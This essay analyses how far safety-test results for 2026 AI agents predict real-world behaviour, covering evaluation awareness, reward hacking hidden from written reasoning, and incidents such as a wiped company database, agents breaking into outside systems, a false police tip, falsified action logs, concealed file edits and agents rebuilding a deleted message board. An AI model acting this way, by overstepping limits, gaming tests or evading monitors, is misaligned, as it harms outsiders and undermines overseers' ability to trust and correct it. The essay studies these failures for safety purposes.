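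Behavior involving credentials is the main exception to the recent improvement at both companies. Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor, even though its serious misconduct fell by roughly half. No Claude release tried to get past a login screen less often than the release before it.

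## How far test results predict behavior in real use

The lower rates for recent models come mostly from tests and replays that their developers ran. Users benefit only if the models are just as careful in real work.

### How a lower score can mislead

A model can get a better score without becoming safer if it recognizes the test and behaves more carefully because of it. Recognizing that it may be in a test is called evaluation awareness, and it affects the measured rate like this:

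measured rate = share of runs recognized × rate when recognized + share not recognized × rate when not recognized

Suppose two models both take a destructive action in 10% of runs when they think the work is real, and never when they suspect a test. The older model suspects a test in 20% of test runs, so it scores 8%. The newer one suspects a test in 70%, so it scores 3%. The newer model's score is less than half the older one's, but both would still act destructively 10% of the time in real work.

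Training can make test results misleading even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If a developer penalizes attacks on planted targets and then tests the model with a planted target, a low score may show only that the model has learned not to attack such targets. A test that relies on the model's written reasoning will miss misconduct that no longer appears there. Other tests leave out the situations where most damage happens, such as a long session with access to a live database.

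Greater capability probably makes some of these problems worse, because a stronger model is better at spotting an artificial setting and can do more without writing down its reasoning.

### Whether models recognize the tests

When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included written reasoning that the model might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

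OpenAI then compared the two models only on tasks where neither had voiced such a suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious (level 3) flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. If suspicion had caused the difference, leaving out the tasks where either model voiced it should have made the difference smaller.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Astra said it suspected a test in about 5,200 of the 54,218 runs. If it would otherwise have misbehaved in those runs as often as Sol did overall, it would have received about 41 flags instead of 34, compared with Sol's 73. For recognition to explain the whole difference, Astra would have had to recognize about 53% of the runs as tests, more than five times as many as it said it suspected. That share could be smaller if Astra mainly recognized the runs that offered a chance to misbehave.

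Astra may detect signs of a simulation without mentioning them, so OpenAI also tested how realistic the replays were by showing GPT-5.6 Sol an original run next to a simulated one and asking which was real. Sol picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the simulated runs look much like real ones, although Astra may be better than Sol at telling them apart.

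Staged scenarios are easier to recognize as tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six staged scenarios. At the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra's output referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's tasks, the model worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models and could falsify the data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that bad data would cause. More runs can't correct for a model behaving differently when it suspects a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of the model's high awareness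 of being tested and the short testing period.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. A benchmark label sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one of peralice's tasks. According to a news report by Upstox, an Indian brokerage, Anthropic found that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally became more compliant. Anthropic still thought its tests could reveal important problems, partly because it also looked at the model's internal activity and at real use.

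### When suspicion makes a model look worse

A model that recognizes a test can also behave more destructively than it would in real use, because it may see no harm in an attack it thinks isn't real. This is the main difficulty with the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, in which Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs.

In some of these attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and made legitimate contributions to a project so that the developers would trust it and later accept malicious code. It also sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

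A model can also be wrong about whether its environment is simulated. In earlier incidents, other companies' models described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. Similar behavior has also occurred with real targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking challenge in which the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

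With so few runs, Mythos 5's true rate could be between about 11% and 35%, and it can't be used to estimate Astra's. Still, the Mythos 5 result makes it harder to dismiss Astra's simulated attacks as play-acting. Clearer instructions cut those attacks to 2 in 500 runs. That drop is also hard to explain by suspicion alone, because a model that attacked only because the targets were fake would have had little reason to stop.

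### Misconduct missing from the written reasoning

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it cheated. If training discourages the model from mentioning shortcuts, the number of cases they detect can fall even though the model keeps taking shortcuts.

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google put pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

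If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A tester who read only the reasoning would have reported that hacking fell by about 10% when it had risen by 26%.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but that reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. During reinforcement learning, Astra also became better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only the reasoning. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. Transformer reports that it solved math problems that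 would take a human expert about half an hour this way.

This matters for the replays because OpenAI writes that it judged misalignment there from the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra writing less about what it was doing.

How much this matters depends on the kind of misconduct. Deleting a cloud folder takes a command, and OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could catch highly destructive actions from the commands alone. It is much harder to tell from actions whether a model hid its doubts or did poor work on purpose. Low-severity flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but they are mostly for things like overstated confidence, so that decline is easier to doubt than a decline in deletions.

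### The dispute over OpenAI's claims

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026 as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". An article in Transformer called this irresponsible, because Astra is often aware of being tested and is harder to monitor than its predecessors. It also quoted worried OpenAI employees, including Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring and feared that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it didn't like.

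The claim also went beyond the evidence, because OpenAI's alignment tests compare Astra with OpenAI's own earlier models and can't show that Astra is better aligned than Claude or Gemini.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, was not encouraged that particular kinds of misconduct fell from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to almost zero in Astra. The drop looked to him like the result of fixing individual problems without changing the drives behind them.

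On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how its tests relate to Astra's training and to stress that passing them does not mean a model will be reliable elsewhere.

"Metagaming" is a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. OpenAI stresses that it can measure this reasoning only when the model writes it down. It uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show. OpenAI says testers can treat results that involve metagaming much like results from a test the model saw during training.

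Metagaming was far more common in the test with the planted target than in the replays. Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the planted target, yet it attacked the target in more than half of its runs, so suspicion doesn't always prevent an attack.

These revisions are a better response to the charge that OpenAI trained Astra on its own tests than to Greenblatt's argument. Training can penalize only the misconduct that graders notice, so a model could learn either to respect limits or to avoid whatever graders tend to catch. In either case, it would score well on a new test of obvious misconduct.

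Comparing the size of the improvement across tests suggests which is closer to the truth. The table includes another OpenAI test, in which an agent with a browsing task can't reach the internet but finds a message board with instructions to do things like disclose private information.

| Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted hacking target | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
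| Follows improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Falsifies research data (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% | Over 99% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office applications | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Works around a warning | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office applications, with an approval policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Takes a serious action in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

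Astra improved most in staged situations where the misconduct is blatant, and least in the replays, which are closest to real work. This pattern could mean that Astra mainly learned to avoid obvious traps, or that its judgment improved, since blatant misconduct is easier to recognize.

False alarms could also make the improvement in the replays look smaller than it is. If 20 of each model's flags were mistakes, the real numbers would be 53 for Sol and 14 for Astra, a reduction of 74%.

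In ordinary coding, it is more sensible to expect destructive behavior to fall by about half than to expect the zeros seen in tests. Even this estimate applies mainly to OpenAI's own staff, whose work, as OpenAI points out, differs from that of outside users.

### What the tests leave out

The replays cover only tasks where OpenAI could recover the state of the workspace. This may exclude some of the riskiest work, since a session that changed outside systems is hard to reconstruct. Each replay covers only the model's next turn after a fixed conversation, so it can't show damage that builds up over several turns. People gave these tasks to older models, so if users trust Astra with harder jobs and more access, the replays won't include those.

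Tests miss some behavior that appears only when agents run together. In internal testing, OpenAI noticed that agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness communicated with each other, but none of the communication tests in the system card measure this.

Test writers can also overlook a way to do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model submitted a made-up tip in which it claimed to have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description.

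Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

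The false tip about a murder is poor evidence that small models are more dangerous, because nobody tested a larger model on the same page. A stronger model might have identified the tip as harmful even though no rule mentioned forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and several others. In some of them, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

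### Damage in real use

The best-known accidental deletion of 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found mismatched login credentials, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and wiped the company's database in nine seconds.

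The outage lasted 30 hours, during which rental companies couldn't see their customer records or bookings. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive or irreversible actions without permission. It wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. This shows that the model could apply the rule afterward, but not that it considered the rule when it ran the command, because a model can write a plausible but false account of its motives.

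Opus 4.6 had failed about a third as often as Opus 4.5 when Anthropic tested them in a simulated production system. The PocketOS deletion is consistent with this result, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still occasionally delete a database. The deletion also shows that the danger in the simulation was realistic.

The reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' home folders are a slightly better check on whether test results predict real use. In OpenAI's earlier tests, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote planted work more often than GPT-5.5 and took more serious actions in replays, so one would expect real deletions. But the reports don't show how often GPT-5.5 deleted home folders, so they can't confirm that the rate went up.

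It is also hard to tell from the reports what made the deletions more likely. Sottiaux found that most of them happened in full-access mode. Suppose 80% did. If 80% of all sessions used that mode, the mode made no difference to the risk. If only 10% of sessions used it, deletions were 36 times as common per session there as in other modes.

### Why incident counts can't show a trend

The number of incidents that become public depends on much more than how careful the agents are:

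reported incidents = number of tasks × chance of damage per task × chance that someone notices and reports it

Suppose agents do a million tasks in one year and cause damage in one of every 10,000. If 10% of these cases become public, there are 10 reported incidents. The next year, agents do five million tasks and cause damage in one of every 20,000, but the press is more interested and 20% of cases become public. There are now 50 reported incidents, even though the rate of damage per task has halved.

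Incident counts can also make recent models look safer than they are, because incidents take time to surface. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models during misconfigured hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed three in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January, in transcripts the first search had missed. A comparison of early 2026 with the summer, made in July, would therefore have undercounted January's incidents.

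Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe. This is much more informative than a bare count, but the rate still depends on which transcripts are included. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, which a model would need to break into an outside system. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the model went out of bounds in about one run in five, on a hard task with live access in every run.

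These rates cover different models and conduct of different severity, so they aren't estimates of the same thing. The most useful denominator for judging whether agents are becoming more careful is the number of tasks in which they had an opportunity to do harm. Dividing by all tasks is better for estimating the total risk to users.

Published rates from real use are often too vague to compare. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found that Claude Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic later gave the same upper limit for Fable 5.1, but one model's true rate could be 100 times the other's with both still below that limit.

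To show a trend, a developer would need to publish the number of tasks and destructive actions for each model, separated by harness, permission mode and whether the agent could reach live data. It would have to search for destructive actions the same way for every model. It should also have people review a random sample of the sessions the search did not flag, to estimate how many cases it missed.

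Comparing how often models take a rare destructive action requires a large number of tasks. OpenAI needed 54,218 tasks to get 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If agents deleted a live database in one of every 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 7.3 million tasks per model to detect a halving of that rate with the same precision. Few tests are that large, but a popular coding agent could handle that many tasks in real use.

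Users also tend to give the newest model their hardest work, which would make it look worse than it is. To avoid this, a developer releasing a new model could randomly assign tasks from consenting users to either the old model or the new one. Both models would then work on the same mix of tasks with real data, and there would be no simulation for them to recognize.

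## What falling rates and rising capability imply for catastrophic accidents

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds and recovered the data two days later. A catastrophic accident would be far larger. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the risk of large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. A catastrophic accident is unintended harm on that scale, caused by the slip or overreach of an agent that was not seeking power.

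Such an accident would also spread further than a lost database and be harder to stop. A deleted database mostly hurts one company and its customers. To cost $1 billion, an accident would probably have to hit many organizations at once, perhaps through shared software, or hit one system that many people depend on, such as a power grid. A company can restore a database from a backup, but not if the same fault has destroyed the backups or keeps returning from other machines.

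Published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe no catastrophic accidents, so there is no rate to track from one model to the next. Any conclusion about such accidents has to come from smaller failures.

### The mountain guide argument

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places.

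The comparison shows only that greater care and greater risk can go together. An experienced guide is still safer than a novice on the same climb. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the claims that more capable models do more harm when they fail, work in ways that are harder to oversee, and are used more widely with less supervision.

Rising capability seems more likely to increase the harm from each case of overreach than from each case of accidental damage. A weak agent with the right access can delete the wrong database as thoroughly as a strong one, but breaking out of a restricted computer takes skill. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from an isolated machine and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, which a weaker model could not have done, and then posted details of its method on several public websites without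 being asked.

The June replays of Claude Code sessions are more direct evidence, because Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview but with wider effects. OpenAI similarly warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that failures of alignment and control can now have more serious effects. It calls GPT-6 Astra both its most aligned model and its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

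Anthropic says a quick look at a more capable model's commands reveals less, because the model often picks methods that an average user wouldn't think of. Automated monitors can do better but can also fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of the hacking test in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated, so it missed the incident. Transformer quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who is deeply worried that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

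Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same kind of behavior. The claim about oversight therefore seems right for a person glancing at an agent's work but less certain for dedicated monitoring. The timing of monitoring matters a great deal for catastrophic accidents, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls monitoring after the fact unsuitable for irreversible actions.

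The best-documented claim is that people use better models more widely and watch them less. Anthropic's staff often gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Those versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the risk they posed to their greater capability and the new uses it allowed, not to worse alignment. This is the closest the published record comes to supporting the mountain guide argument, but the model's system card gives no comparable incident count for earlier models.

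Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before releasing it internally but didn't foresee how much risk the early versions posed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company found its exposure "growing faster than our defenses", partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls and monitoring. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

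However, more capable models do not have to be used more widely or for riskier tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

### How much growth cancels a lower rate

In the formula for expected harm, a lower rate leaves the total unchanged when

growth in exposure × growth in severity = old rate ÷ new rate

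In Anthropic's simulated production test, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. If those rates applied to real work, total harm would return to its earlier level if the number of tasks times the average harm per failure grew 31-fold. Eight times as many tasks and four times as much harm per failure would be slightly more than enough. In OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, the number of serious actions fell by about half from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, so about twice as many tasks would cancel the improvement even if severity didn't change.

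| Comparison | Change in rate | Growth that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, simulated production test | 25.0% to 0.8% | 31-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, simulated production test | 8.2% to 0.8% | 10-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, April replay test | 40–48% to 18–25% | About 2-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, unintended outcomes in office applications | 18.8% to 3.4% | 5.5-fold |
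| GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, serious actions in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% to 0.063% | 2.1-fold |

The break-even point depends heavily on the choice of test. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it is tenfold growth in a staged emergency but only about twofold growth in replays of real sessions. OpenAI's tests show the same gap. The replays are probably the better guide to ordinary work, and they leave much less room for growth. OpenAI's counts are small, so they are compatible with a break-even point anywhere from about 1.4-fold to 3.2-fold growth.

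These rates come from tests and don't measure how often accidents happen in real use. The production test puts the agent in an emergency that most users never face, and its totals include runs in which the agent just gave up. Neither company has published how much exposure and severity grew between the releases, so the figures can't show whether total harm rose or fell.

The margins can show how long an improvement would last at an assumed pace of growth. A 31-fold margin is about five doublings, while OpenAI's is slightly more than one. If exposure multiplied by severity doubled every six months (an invented figure), growth would use up the larger margin in two and a half years and the smaller one in about seven months.

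Users may also give an agent more work when they see it fail less often. If it failed half as often but did twice as much work, the total harm would stay the same. But people or older models would otherwise have done some of that work, and they also delete things by mistake. The increase in damage by agents can therefore be larger than the increase in overall damage.

### Rare disasters and average rates

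The break-even calculation uses average severity, which can hide most of the danger. If agents take 10,000 destructive actions a year and nearly all of them cost about $1,000 to put right, these ordinary actions do $10 million of damage a year. If one in a million actions instead costs $1 billion, such disasters add another $10 million a year on average, although the chance of even one in a given year is only 1%.

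Now suppose a more careful model halves the number of destructive actions, but its wider access raises the yearly chance of a disaster to 3%. Expected damage rises from $20 million to $35 million a year. But in 97 years out of 100 there is no disaster and the damage falls by half, to $5 million, so almost anyone who looked at the record would conclude that the new model was safer.

Tests of the usual size are too small to detect a change like this. Even if none of OpenAI's 54,218 replayed tasks contained a catastrophic action, the test alone couldn't rule out a true rate as high as about one in 18,000, or 55 catastrophes per million tasks. Experience from real use makes a rate that high implausible.

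OpenAI's severity scale doesn't separate the worst accidents either. The highest level requires a broader misaligned plan, so a reckless agent without one could do enormous damage and still get the same level 3 rating as one that deleted a cloud folder. A halving of level 3 flags therefore doesn't show whether the most harmful of them became more or less common.

Staged tests have a different gap. Anthropic admits that its automated audits cannot easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where Mythos Preview's worst behavior occurred.

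A long record of real use is better evidence, but only against disasters frequent enough to have happened in that time. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6 in March and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. A record that short can rule out a disaster that happens weekly, but it is little evidence against one that happens every ten years.

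The record was also incomplete, because Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August.

### The break-ins of 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that agents can harm outsiders while only trying to finish a task. In one set, four Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during misconfigured hacking tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access.

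Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped when it realized they were real. Mythos 5 entered a security company's database using credentials leaked from a system that had installed its malicious package. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

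Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its fuller assessment found that the models were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, and that they reasoned in a biased way, reading the evidence to justify continuing. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, they were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been at the time.

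Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to avoid oversight. It doesn't consider the behavior a new kind of misalignment, but the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known problems can be. It also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The second incident was much larger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

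Many of the agents had impossible tasks but still tried to get a passing score. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

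METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information. The team reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. The share of agents that misbehaved would have been fairly low, and it would not have shown that hundreds of them were attacking the same company together.

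### When copies fail together

Millions of people may use copies of the same model. If one copy misinterprets a situation, every other copy in that situation may make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 companies each run an agent that has a 1% chance of losing the company's data during a certain software update. If the agents fail independently, one company loses data on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. Suppose instead that all 100 use the same model and the fault lies in the model, so that either all the agents fail or none do. The average is still one company, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 lose their data. Each agent's failure rate is 1% in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

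The Opus 4.7 incident is a small real example of a shared error. The model ran the same exercise four separate times and attacked the same company each time. It correctly recognized that the company was real, but it assumed the exercise allowed the attack and almost never questioned that assumption. Four runs of a single exercise can't show how common shared errors are, particularly as the runs also shared a misleading setup.

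Copies of a model don't always act alike. The research model that stopped its attack seems to have been partly lucky, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the same situation. Hägele and colleagues distinguish bias, the errors a model repeats, from variance, its random errors. Copies share the repeated errors, but the random ones differ from copy to copy. If random errors become less common as models improve, accidents may become rarer, but a larger share of those that remain could affect many users at once. This is only an inference, because Hägele and colleagues didn't measure accidents.

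Having a second model review risky commands helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In April, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to check proposed code changes, including those written by Mythos Preview. Two models from the same developer differ more than two copies of one model do, but they may still miss the same problems.

Failures can also spread when agents communicate. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The attackers ran on more than one model, since the evaluations used GPT-5.6 Sol, an especially persistent internal model and others.

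Three months earlier, Anthropic had argued that a person would probably notice if harmful plans or information spread to hundreds of copies of Mythos Preview within a few days. This claim was about Anthropic's own monitored systems, so an incident at OpenAI doesn't refute it. But noticing may not be enough to stop the agents. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that after OpenAI deleted the message board and revoked credentials, the agents rebuilt the board by another method and resumed working together.

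### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned actions by its models as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised the rating to "low" and cited the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The new rating is a judgment, and there is no measured increase behind it. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's detailed arguments still supported "very low", and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The August report breaks each type of risk into three factors:

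risk = chance that the misbehavior occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Fewer destructive actions would make misbehavior less likely, but greater capability could raise the expected harm and help a model get past safeguards.

The rating is also limited to misaligned actions inside powerful organizations that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as corrupting safety research or leaving hidden flaws in code. Anthropic explicitly excludes honest mistakes. If an agent sincerely mistook a hospital's live system for a test copy, the estimate would not cover the accident, no matter how many patients it harmed.

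Thezvi objects that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm, although most of the harm in the OpenAI incidents was incidental. The objection is fair for honest mistakes, but Anthropic does count unintended side effects if the action that caused them was misaligned. In its April assessment, for example, Anthropic considered it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview would work around a security restriction and leave a permanent weakness behind, which an agent could do while trying only to finish its job.

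Thezvi also questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehavior. The company did not notice the possible internet access in about 141,000 test runs until the news from OpenAI led it to search its own records.

### Reasons to expect fewer disasters

There is a serious case that better models will make catastrophic accidents less likely. They are more likely to notice damage, and noticing it early can keep a small accident from becoming a large one. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the two strongest performers recognized the danger more often than the other models did after doing harm. A capable agent can also help repair what it broke and strengthen the barriers around other agents. Anthropic, for example, uses its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes.

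People can repair damage only if it is reversible and the agent reports it. Leaked data, for example, can't be taken back. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. One edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the project's history. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and found none with the final version.

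Developers have also reduced overreach quickly when they trained against it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits system in more than half of OpenAI's test runs, and Astra, released about two months later, never did. These results also may not carry over well to real use, but such a large and fast improvement makes it unlikely that capable agents are bound to be reckless.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the view that much of this behavior has causes that developers can remove. Anthropic deliberately trained one of its models on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated outside systems to get high scores. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Since the researchers compared one model before and after training, a difference in capability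 is unlikely to explain the result.

These causes have been harder to remove than to identify. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them as problematic. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some faulty environments went unnoticed.

The most practical reason for optimism is that people decide what agents can access. In Anthropic's tests, someone left the internet connection open, and the models ran without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the incidents are poor evidence of how agents behave for ordinary users, who have those safeguards.

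People will keep making configuration mistakes, and they give agents access because it is useful. An agent that is safe only when everyone sets its permissions correctly will eventually run with the wrong permissions.

### Hobbhahn and Mitchell on the same incidents

By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had reported on a hacking challenge that gave AI models live internet access. In 122 runs with seven models, it counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope, which occurred in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

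Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees an old problem in AI systems that find unexpected shortcuts to the goals people give them. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident, and that the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

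Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, puts more weight on what the agents did with their access. They repeatedly took unauthorized routes at several companies when those routes looked useful. He argues that developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this and still haven't managed it. He also thinks the science is too immature to show whether the behavior is inevitable.

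The two readings are largely compatible, since Mitchell's explains why the agents had the opportunity and Hobbhahn's concerns how often they take one. Mitchell's account fits the hacking tests well. It fits less well with office and coding work, where agents have searched for credentials and worked around barriers although nobody asked them to hack anything. Scientific American also notes that in some of the institute's runs, the agents broke their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

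The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers, which further supports Hobbhahn's point about several companies. His claim that developers can't get this right looks weaker since September, when Astra did much better than its predecessor on nearly every such test. But Astra still attacked outside targets in some of the institute's simulated challenges.

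Restricting what agents can reach limits the damage whether the fault lies mainly with the agents or with the people who deploy them, so the disagreement matters less for catastrophic accidents than it may seem. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common factor in the incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. He thinks the larger question is who will be responsible once businesses put agents into general use, and he wants people to be held accountable for what their agents do.
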